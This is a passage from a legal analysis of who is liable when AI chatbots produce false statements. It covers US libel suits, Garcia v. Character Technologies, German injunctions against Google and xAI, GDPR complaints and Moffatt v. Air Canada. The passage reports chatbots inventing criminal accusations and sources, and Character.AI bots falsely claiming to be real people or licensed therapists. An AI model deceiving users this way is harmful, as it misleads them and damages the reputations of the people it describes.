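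The plaintiff must also prove fault, and the level of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence for this must be clear and convincing. Someone who is prominent only in a particular controversy, a "limited-purpose public figure", must meet the same standard for statements about that controversy. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have.

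The man in the A-B-C case is a private person, so proving negligence would be enough to establish fault. A politician would have to prove actual malice, which depends on what somebody knew or suspected. That would be much harder, because nobody at A, B or C had seen the sentence before the chatbot generated it. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

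### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement (Lambert, *Defamation in the AI Age*, 2025). Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia court.

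Riehl was unlikely to believe the accusation, because he sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT made things up. The ABA Journal reports that when he first gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, it responded that it couldn't open the link, and it produced the accusation only after more requests. He found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

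Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without explaining why. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had exchanged evidence, she gave OpenAI summary judgment, a judgment without a trial, for three independent reasons.

Cason's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts, given the warnings he had seen and the contradictions in the answers. Riehl himself had not believed it.

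The second reason was that Walters could not show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the model would hallucinate. Cason rejected this because it would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had no evidence of this. He also could not prove actual malice, which he had to do because Cason considered him a public figure. An expert for OpenAI had testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucination were industry-leading, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Walters did not try to rebut this.

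Finally, Walters conceded in his testimony that the output hadn't harmed him, so he had no loss to compensate. He also couldn't claim punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The ruling on negligence matters most for the A-B-C case. Under it, the man can't win by showing that everyone knows language models invent things. He would need an expert to explain which precautions a careful firm takes, such as checking truthfulness after fine-tuning or blocking questions about private people's criminal records. The experiments on early stopping are evidence of this kind, but he would have to pay somebody to present them. Goldman also sees a problem with measuring care by industry practice, because OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

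The ruling on the reader is easier to dispute. Goldman observes that if disclaimers were always enough, there would be no point in suing AI companies for libel. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, sees some good in the outcome because it encourages developers to be open about their products' flaws. Volokh has argued that a communication can be defamatory even if its readers realise the risk of error is considerable, which seems right. People lose jobs over rumours that nobody fully believes, and an employer who reads that an applicant has a fraud conviction may choose someone else without working out how likely the chatbot is to be wrong.

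*Walters* is also one trial court's decision on unusual facts. Lambert asks what would happen if many people had received the output, if they had believed it, or if the victim had warned the company or could connect the output to particular losses. The two main cases against Google raise all of these points.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a notorious white supremacist. Bard would also argue for his execution when asked. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini.

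Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI generated after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. According to him, these included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had raped a minor or been accused of it, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. He says the AI also made up sources. Google hasn't argued that any of these claims are true.

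One of the accusations, that Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, came up four times in two weeks. He had sued Meta in April 2025 over the same false claim from its chatbot, and they settled that August. Many news articles about the Meta case mentioned him alongside the riot, which might be why Google's models repeated the claim, much as Copilot falsely described a court reporter as a criminal.

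Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. It didn't rely on Section 230 in the motion. For this motion, it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments. She asked whether it was reasonably conceivable that Starbuck could win if his allegations were true, which is an easier test to meet than the "plausible" standard in federal courts.

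On publication, Google objected that Starbuck hadn't identified who received the 22 statements. Recipients are hard for plaintiffs to identify in chatbot cases because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, writes each answer separately, and the victim normally sees only the answers he asked for himself. A statement that reached only Starbuck wouldn't count as published. He cited two unnamed people who had asked him about such accusations, and said that his children and colleagues had received some. He also cited the chatbot's own output, which put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917.

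Google replied that Starbuck couldn't call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its output. Adams thought it at least possible that the software tracked its users and had counted correctly. That was enough, because she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour.

The figure is almost worthless as evidence. A language model doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a precise number with no source is what one would expect it to invent. But Google has, or had, such records, so the lawsuit can now move from the chatbot's claim to the company's logs. A plaintiff who can't get past this first stage never sees those logs. Adams's approach therefore seems fair, even though she had to take an unreliable number seriously.

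Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams answered that Delaware requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believe it. She added that Cason had decided the effect of OpenAI's disclaimers after reviewing evidence about who saw which warnings. Google had no such evidence in the record yet, so its argument can't be decided at this stage.

To support his allegation of actual malice, Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, Google would have defamed him on purpose. Google argued that he must have manipulated the chatbot into saying it. Adams called the theory "sensational" but wouldn't disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence, since the model might be able to review its own design.

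Courts are unlikely to give much weight to a model's answers about itself. Models learn to produce text about themselves in the same way as text about anything else, and they often agree with a suggestion in the question. Grok's answer about its own "white genocide" posts contradicted xAI's explanation of them. If courts gave such answers much weight, anybody could produce a confession by asking enough times. An internal email or a record of the training instructions would be far better evidence.

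Starbuck's letters are a stronger basis for the claim. Adams hadn't seen them, but she could imagine that they listed the same accusations and reached the people who oversee the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but didn't. The people who knew also have to be the ones responsible for the output, and Google argued that its legal department wasn't responsible for what the AI wrote. Adams replied that running such a system is a team effort, so the lawyers might be among those responsible.

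Other traditional signs of malice are hard to apply to software. Courts have treated invented sources as a sign of malice because a reporter who makes up a source knows it is fake. When a model invents a source, that doesn't show what any employee knew. Warnings from the victim therefore matter a great deal in these cases. Without them, it is hard to see how a public figure could prove actual malice, unless somebody had deliberately set the model up to produce falsehoods.

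On damage, Starbuck alleged that he fears attacks on his family and has received death threats. Adams held that this emotional distress was enough even under Tennessee's stricter rule. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, suggests that the ruling could make Google liable for Bard's statements from 2023. Adams's opinion is narrower, because those statements aren't among the 22 and Starbuck uses them only as evidence that Google knew about the problem.

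Adams groups Bard, Gemini and Gemma together as "Google AI". This is convenient at an early stage, but it hides how much less control Google has over Gemma. Google runs Gemini itself and could block its answers about Starbuck, but it can't do that for copies of Gemma that other people run, even after withdrawing the model from AI Studio. If one of the 22 statements came from a copy on another company's server, Google would have a good argument that it neither published the statement nor could have stopped it. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams didn't require this at the pleading stage.

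### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric is a Minnesota solar contractor with about 200 employees. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said their Google searches had turned up a settlement between the company and the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company.

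Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) names Google LLC as the only defendant. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. It says the summaries contained an accusation that appeared in none of the numerous sources they cited.

The case differs from *Walters* on nearly every point that helped OpenAI. The company appears to be a private figure, so it would have to prove only negligence, and some readers apparently believed the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who brought up the supposed lawsuit in March 2025 and cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive assured them the information was false. Volokh, who runs the blog, thinks such evidence of economic loss makes the case considerably stronger than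 earlier ones.

The only significant ruling so far in Wolf River's case against Google concerns which court should hear it. Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June 2025. A defendant has 30 days to do this after learning that the case qualifies, which here meant learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. Wolf River had sent Google a letter on 14 March claiming $24.7 million in losses for 2024 alone, so in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google had missed the deadline and returned the case to Minnesota state court. Volokh notes that large companies usually prefer federal courts, which have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily.

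Wolf River still has to prove the amount of its damages. By June its estimate had grown to between $110 million and $210 million, and Google will surely ask how many cancellations had other causes. Wolf River must also show that Google was careless. The design of AI Overviews may help, because the product displays its sources. A jury can easily understand whether Google should have checked that a linked page mentions a lawsuit before reporting one. When a chatbot answers from its weights alone, like the one in the A-B-C case, its answer has no linked page to be checked against.

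### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Two days after Cason's judgment, a federal court in Florida published a ruling on claims against both a model's supplier and its deployer. Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots called Characters, many of them based on fictional people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, became deeply attached to some of the Characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

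Garcia also sued Google because of its ties to Character Technologies, alleging that Google had invented and first built the model underlying the app. The company's founders had built the language model LaMDA at Google, but Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left and founded Character Technologies that November. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back.

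In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the plaintiff's claims. As in *Starbuck*, the judge assumed that her allegations were true.

#### Google as the maker of a component

Under Florida law, a company that makes a part can be liable for harm from the finished product if the part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in building the part into the product and the combination was defective. In an earlier case, a car seat manufacturer escaped liability under the second rule, even though it had designed the seats with the car company, because most parts are meant to be built into other products.

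The court ruled that Google wouldn't have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. It compared this to a generic drug company copying a brand-name company's label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. Those allegations were enough for the claim against Google to proceed.

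B and C are running A's actual weights, which look like a component in the plain sense, so A can't compare itself to a company whose published ideas somebody imitated. The man would then have to show that the weights were defective when A released them, which again depends on comparing A's model with B's. He couldn't easily use the second rule, since A had no part in building B's version or C's chatbot. A developer whose engineers help an API customer adapt a model is more exposed to liability under that rule.

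Garcia could also proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, and ordinary business services don't count. The court accepted that Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could show knowledge, and that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. A couldn't be liable this way for B's archive, because A knew nothing about it. It seems Meta wouldn't be liable in the case of CopyCop either, at least for help it gave before it knew who was using Llama.

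*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the Character.AI app as a Google creation that the company spun out and then partly took back. But a Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google did not design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer called the ruling historic.

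#### From a death to a falsehood

The court treated the app as a product only where the claims came from its design, not from the "ideas or expressions" in it. A false sentence about a man's criminal record seems a lot like an expression, so he would do better to complain about the design of C's service, for example that it had no way to report a false answer. The court counted Garcia's complaint about missing reporting tools as a design claim.

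The court also found that the companies had a duty of care because they had released something that created a foreseeable risk they could control. C fits that description, while A fits it before release but much less well afterwards.

One of Garcia's claims, under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, did concern false statements. She alleged that many Characters insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. The court let this claim continue because she alleged that her son had believed the Characters were real. She hadn't alleged that he believed the therapists were licensed, so that falsehood gave her claim less support. Customers can use such laws when a chatbot deceives them, but the laws are a poor fit for the man in the A-B-C case because the chatbot deceived somebody else about him.

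The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots write. The court wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. Libel plaintiffs would find it awkward to argue that the output isn't speech, because they need it to be a statement that somebody published. If courts accepted both positions, public figures suing over chatbots might no longer have to prove actual malice, because that rule comes from the First Amendment.

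Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before any court decided whether Google had made a component. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the settlement, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The 2025 order doesn't bind other courts, but plaintiffs can cite it as a reasoned decision that a model's supplier may have to defend itself alongside the company that runs the app.

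### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself under a court's supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it short of cash. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) connects the filing with the families' lawsuits. The filing doesn't blame the lawsuits alone, and an app that is expensive to run might have failed without them.

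Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debts at more than $50 million. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Spreading $32 million across $50 million of debt would give creditors 64 cents on the dollar. People with unpaid damages claims would probably get less, since secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first and each additional claim reduces the shares. Bankruptcy courts can also approve sales that free the buyer from most existing claims, so victims may not be able to sue the buyer.

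Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a large group of state attorneys general notified the court of "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale must address. Their notice may protect future users, but it doesn't add money for people with claims against the company.

It matters a great deal to those people whether they can also sue Google, because a judgment against a bankrupt deployer may be worth a fraction of its face value, while Google could pay any plausible award in full. In the A-B-C case, C is also likely to be a small company, and B may be a hobbyist. But a rich supplier helps the victim only to the extent that it is liable. Florida, for instance, generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, much as California does for non-economic harm, so the victim would lose most of a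 bankrupt deployer's share.

### No independent fine-tuner

None of these cases involved a company that had fine-tuned somebody else's model. Neither did two smaller cases that Lambert describes, Starbuck's suit against Meta and Jeffery Battle's against Microsoft. Battle, a technologist, sued after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

| Case | Model's maker | Who ran the service | Position in December 2026 |
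|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI | OpenAI | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Google | Google, as alleged | Google must defend the claim |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Meta | Meta | Settled, August 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Google | Google | Returned to Minnesota court, January 2026 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | OpenAI | Microsoft | Court sent the case to arbitration |
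| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Character Technologies, allegedly with Google | Character Technologies | Settled, January 2026 |

Among the libel suits, *Battle* is closest to the A-B-C case because one company had built a product on another company's model. But it went to arbitration, which is private and produces no precedent. Arbitration normally depends on an agreement, so a firm's terms of service can affect the victim of a falsehood if he is also its customer.

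Character.AI also let users create Characters by writing a name and a description, roughly as a deployer writes a system prompt. Garcia alleged that these Characters still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. This reasoning fits a short description, but B's training on a whole news archive could change a model much more.

Without a decision involving a fine-tuner, it is unclear whether B would count as a publisher. C is the obvious candidate because its chatbot displayed the accusation, while B never communicated with the user. The question is unsettled even when only one company is involved. OpenAI argued early in *Walters* that ChatGPT's output isn't publication, but Cason decided the case on other grounds. If B didn't publish anything, the libel claim against it fails. The man would then have to argue that B made a defective component, and B would answer that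 his complaint is really about words rather than a defect.

Warnings are also less likely to reach every company when several are involved. Starbuck could write to Google, which had made the model and ran the service. The man in the A-B-C case would write to C, and unless C passed the letter on, A and B could truthfully say they did not know about the complaint. The letter would weaken C's position, since a firm that ignores a specific complaint about a named person will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

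If his suit against C survived a motion to dismiss, the man could demand C's records and learn about B from them. But many states allow only a year or two to sue for libel, and Cason's two rulings in *Walters* were 16 months apart, so the deadline for suing B might pass before he learned that B existed.

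## Court decisions in Europe, Canada and China

In Germany, the man in the A-B-C case could get a court to ban the accusation within weeks, without proving that any firm had been careless. He would have to prove fault only if he also wanted damages under ordinary German law. In Canada and China, courts decided the best-known chatbot cases on the question of fault and reached opposite results.

In most of these cases, as in the American libel suits, one company both made the model and ran the service. The defendants most like C are a cosmetic clinic and an airline.

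| Decision | Defendant's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, February 2024 | Ran the chatbot; maker not stated | About C$812 for the customer |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | xAI made the model and ran the account | Ban on one statement |
| Hangzhou, reported early 2026 | Made the model and ran the app | Claim dismissed |
| Hamm, May 2026 | Clinic ran a chatbot that, it said, a contractor had built | Ban; appeal allowed |
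| Munich, May 2026 | Google made the model and ran the service | Ban on most of the statements; not final in June |
| Aachen, September 2026 | Google made the model and ran the service | Ban on three texts |

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The fullest judgment comes from LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts (LG is short for *Landgericht*). The plaintiffs were a publishing house and its subsidiary. On 20 January 2026, a Google search combined the name of their online shop, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the shop trapped customers in subscriptions and changed names to avoid identification. The overview also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

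Google's system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The source it listed first was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. According to PPC Land, Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

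Under German law, someone whose reputation is being harmed can demand that an "interferer" stop, whether or not the interferer was at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect one contributes to another's wrong, for instance by linking to a defamatory page. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a search engine does not have to act until it receives a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

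The Munich judges treated Google as a direct interferer because they considered the overview its own statement. The overview summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings, and opened by confirming the searcher's suspicion. Above all, it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges added that Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms. Even claims that may have come from customer reviews counted as Google's, because the AI had reworded them.

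The Munich judges also refused to apply the Federal Court of Justice's 2018 rule, which protected search engines because people can't find their way around the internet without them and because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The judges said that ordinary links already help people find their way, so the overview isn't needed for that, and that Google can compare its own text with the pages it used without contacting anyone. For the same reasons, they denied Google the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act.

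That comparison is a sensible check, but if Google removed every claim that its sources didn't support, it would lose many true answers along with the false ones. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct ones.

Google also argued that users can open the links and know they shouldn't blindly trust AI. The judges compared the overview to a magazine's front page. German courts hold publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made sense by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges observed that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness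 Google claimed for it.

Their argument about remedies is the most relevant to the A-B-C case. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to act on a falsehood that takes investigation to recognise. The man accused of fraud is in the same position, since no journalist in B's archive wrote that a court had convicted him. The argument shows that somebody should answer to him, but it doesn't help decide which of the three firms that should be.

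The judges left open whether a company must check a generated statement before anyone complains. They thought a duty might arise only after a complaint, but this did not affect the outcome because the publishers had complained twice. They refused to limit responsibility to obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it is.

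German law protects opinions more strongly than statements of fact, and the judges classed some of the accusations, including the one about subscription traps, as opinions. The publishers still won on these because the opinions were based on a false connection to other companies. The judges also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, since an algorithm had produced the opinions and no person held them. For damaging factual claims, such as the one about unanswered letters, Google had to prove that they were true and could not.

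Two of the publishers' requests failed. One concerned the claim that they cooperated with a debt collector. The judges didn't find it damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't disproved it. The other concerned selling subscriptions in a dubious way. The judges found no such statement in either overview, although the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

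The judgment is a preliminary injunction and awards no damages. Google must not repeat the claims and faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ban isn't limited to Germany. The text had already changed by the time of the judgment, but Google hadn't signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and the judges couldn't rule out that the system would generate the same claims again.

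On 11 June Google told The Decoder that the decision was "not yet final", and a day later Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that the company would appeal. No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December.

If the model and the service had belonged to separate firms, the Munich reasoning would support opposite conclusions about C. C introduced the AI and offers it to users, which makes the accusation look like C's own statement. But C has no influence over the algorithm beyond its instructions and filters, and its chatbot cites no pages to compare with the answer. A and B could at most be indirect interferers, which under German law requires that they knowingly contributed to the harm and had the legal means to prevent it. After a complaint, A might meet that test if C uses A's API, but is unlikely to if C runs its own copy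 of the weights.

### Aachen, Hamburg and Berlin

A doctor in Aachen had almost the same problem as the man in the A-B-C case. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes an order of 24 September 2026 about Google's AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes full answers. The doctor had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital. When someone searched his name with the German word for suspension from work, AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all belonged to another former professor.

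He complained on the day he found out, and Google told him it would take no action. A letter from his lawyer did not change that. Less than four weeks after his first complaint, the court banned the three texts he had complained of. It adopted the Munich reasoning and put weight on Google's refusal to act despite knowing the facts. The court accepted a sworn statement as enough evidence that the accusations were false, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had concerned somebody else.

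The Aachen judges also thought Google could have discovered the error by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI. That is a poor test, because a model that changes its answer in response to objections would also let a guilty person get a true report removed. Checking the answer against its sources would be safer.

On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding, including Campact, a campaign group. LG Hamburg (2025) banned xAI from making the claim about Campact on 23 September, without an oral hearing. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation in that context, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had the chance to respond but submitted nothing on this point.

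The Hamburg judges didn't think users would take the claim less seriously because an AI had written it. Grok described its own answers as based on facts, which the judges thought made people trust the claim more. They held xAI responsible as the operator of the @grok account and found that the company had at least adopted the statement by presenting it on that account. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court took the case because the post was in German and aimed at Germans. The published copy of the order doesn't show whether it became final.

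xAI had also made the model, but the judges never relied on that. On their reasoning, C would be responsible for whatever its chatbot publishes under C's name, and it wouldn't matter whether the fault lay in A's model or B's training. This suits the man well, since he knows only C's name. It gives him no claim against B, though, so C could take the chatbot offline while B's version continued to make the same accusation on other sites.

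In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees a line of case law forming in these rulings. He includes a September 2025 Frankfurt case that arose from a plastic surgery dispute. The court found that Google's AI overview wasn't false when read as a whole, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false one.

A Berlin decision from June 2026 (LG Berlin II, 2026) fits less well with the other decisions. A perfume company had objected to AI summaries comparing its brands with cheap imitations. According to *LG Berlin II* (Beckmann, 2026), the judges held that the search engine had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. Grünecker prefers this approach and thinks the Munich approach could greatly expand liability.

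The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin judges had to decide whether the company had used another party's trademark in its own commercial communication, a narrower question than who made a false statement. They also described the summaries as passing on comparisons made by third-party sites, whereas the Munich overview had invented a connection. Under either approach, a company would find it hard to blame another website for a false report of a criminal conviction that appears in no source.

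### The clinic in Hamm

A cosmetic clinic's chatbot falsely told users that the clinic's two doctors, who called themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued under the law against misleading advertising, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the judges refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.

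The clinic said an outside company had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's website texts, which contained no false claim about the doctors' titles. It argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, bad training data or a missing safeguard had caused the answer. The judges didn't need to establish the cause, because the clinic operated the chatbot and could decide how it communicated with customers. The answers were therefore the clinic's own commercial conduct.

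The judges took the clinic's fixes as proof of its control over the bot. After the association's warning, the clinic had switched the bot off, added an instruction to answer neutrally when the word for "specialist" came up, and installed a filter to suppress that word. This reasoning could discourage firms from fixing errors if courts applied it in damages cases, but here the clinic only had to stop making the claim and pay €260 in costs.

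Of the European rulings, the Hamm decision is the clearest warning to C. C could block answers about people's criminal records just as the clinic blocked a job title, and doubt about whether A or B caused the error wouldn't protect C. But the clinic was promoting its own business. A false statement about a stranger isn't advertising, so the man would have to use the law on personality rights. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported in June that the decision was not final and that an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was permitted. If the clinic pursued the appeal, Germany's highest civil court could decide the first of these cases about a firm that ran a chatbot it hadn't built.

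### Data protection and the duty of accuracy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only natural persons, so the man can use it but the Munich publishers couldn't. It requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. He can complain to a regulator for free, and he can also sue.

The best-known complaint of this kind concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the output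 and adjust the model.

OpenAI had two possible defences. The first was the warning under the chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A taskforce of European data protection authorities had already concluded in 2024 that such warnings help users but don't satisfy the duty of accuracy. The second was that the answer had changed because ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people. noyb replied that the false data might still be inside the model. noyb had faced this difficulty in a 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth, when OpenAI said it could block answers about a person but couldn't correct them.

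Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by December 2026. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, and the GDPR normally gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment. noyb had directed the Norwegian complaint at the American company, arguing that the Irish office didn't make the decisions about the product. Someone who needs a false accusation removed quickly would do better in the Aachen court than with a complaint to a regulator.

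OpenAI made the model and ran the service, so Holmen knew whom to accuse. When a model changes hands, the GDPR assigns duties to the "controller", whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. A is the controller when it trains its model on text about people. B is the controller when it fine-tunes the model on its news archive, because it chose the data and the purpose. C is the controller for the chatbot's conversations with the public, including the answer about the man.

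If C accesses the model through an API, the developer usually describes itself as C's processor. That might be right for a single answer, but not for the training, which the developer carried out for its own purposes.

Whether the weights contain personal data is also disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store any, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, was more cautious and said regulators should decide case by case. If the Hamburg authority is right, the man can make C suppress the answer but can't make A or B change a model. If the weights do contain data about him, A and B may have obligations to him too. The Board also expects a firm that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the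 model's developer processed personal data unlawfully.

A less prominent rule may help the man most. Anyone can ask a controller what data it holds about them and, if it got the data from somewhere else, for any available information on the source. The controller normally has a month to reply. In the United States he might learn about B only after surviving a motion to dismiss, while in Europe he could write to C and ask where the accusation came from. C might reply that it holds no such data, or that it can't tell. Still, C would find it hard to justify hiding the name of the company that supplied its model.

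The GDPR also allows compensation for non-material harm, such as distress or damage to reputation, which the new product liability directive leaves out. Controllers that took part in the same unlawful processing are jointly and severally liable, except any that proves it was in no way responsible. A might therefore avoid liability by showing that its model never made the accusation, while B and C could each owe the full sum. Showing that training and deployment were the same processing would be difficult, since B might claim that its part ended when it handed over the model.

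### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow requests after the trip, and the airline refused to refund him.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided a case about Air Canada's chatbot in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, had told a customer. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

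To succeed in his claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him wrong information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The Munich judges later dismissed a similar argument from Google about links.

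The tribunal required very little evidence of carelessness. It held that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, although nobody had explained how the chatbot worked or who had built it. Mark Walters, by contrast, lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful company would have done. An important difference is that an airline knows its own fare rules and can easily test whether its chatbot states them correctly, whereas OpenAI can't know the truth about every person a user might mention.

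When the developer, fine-tuner and deployer are separate firms, *Moffatt* supports holding the company that invites customers to rely on its chatbot responsible for the advice. A and B would be involved only if C tried to recover its money from them under a contract. But the rule depends on the victim's reliance, and the man in the A-B-C case didn't rely on anything, although an employer who rejected him because of the chatbot did. The decision also doesn't bind any court, since small claims rulings of this kind aren't precedents.

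### The Hangzhou decision and China's rules for providers

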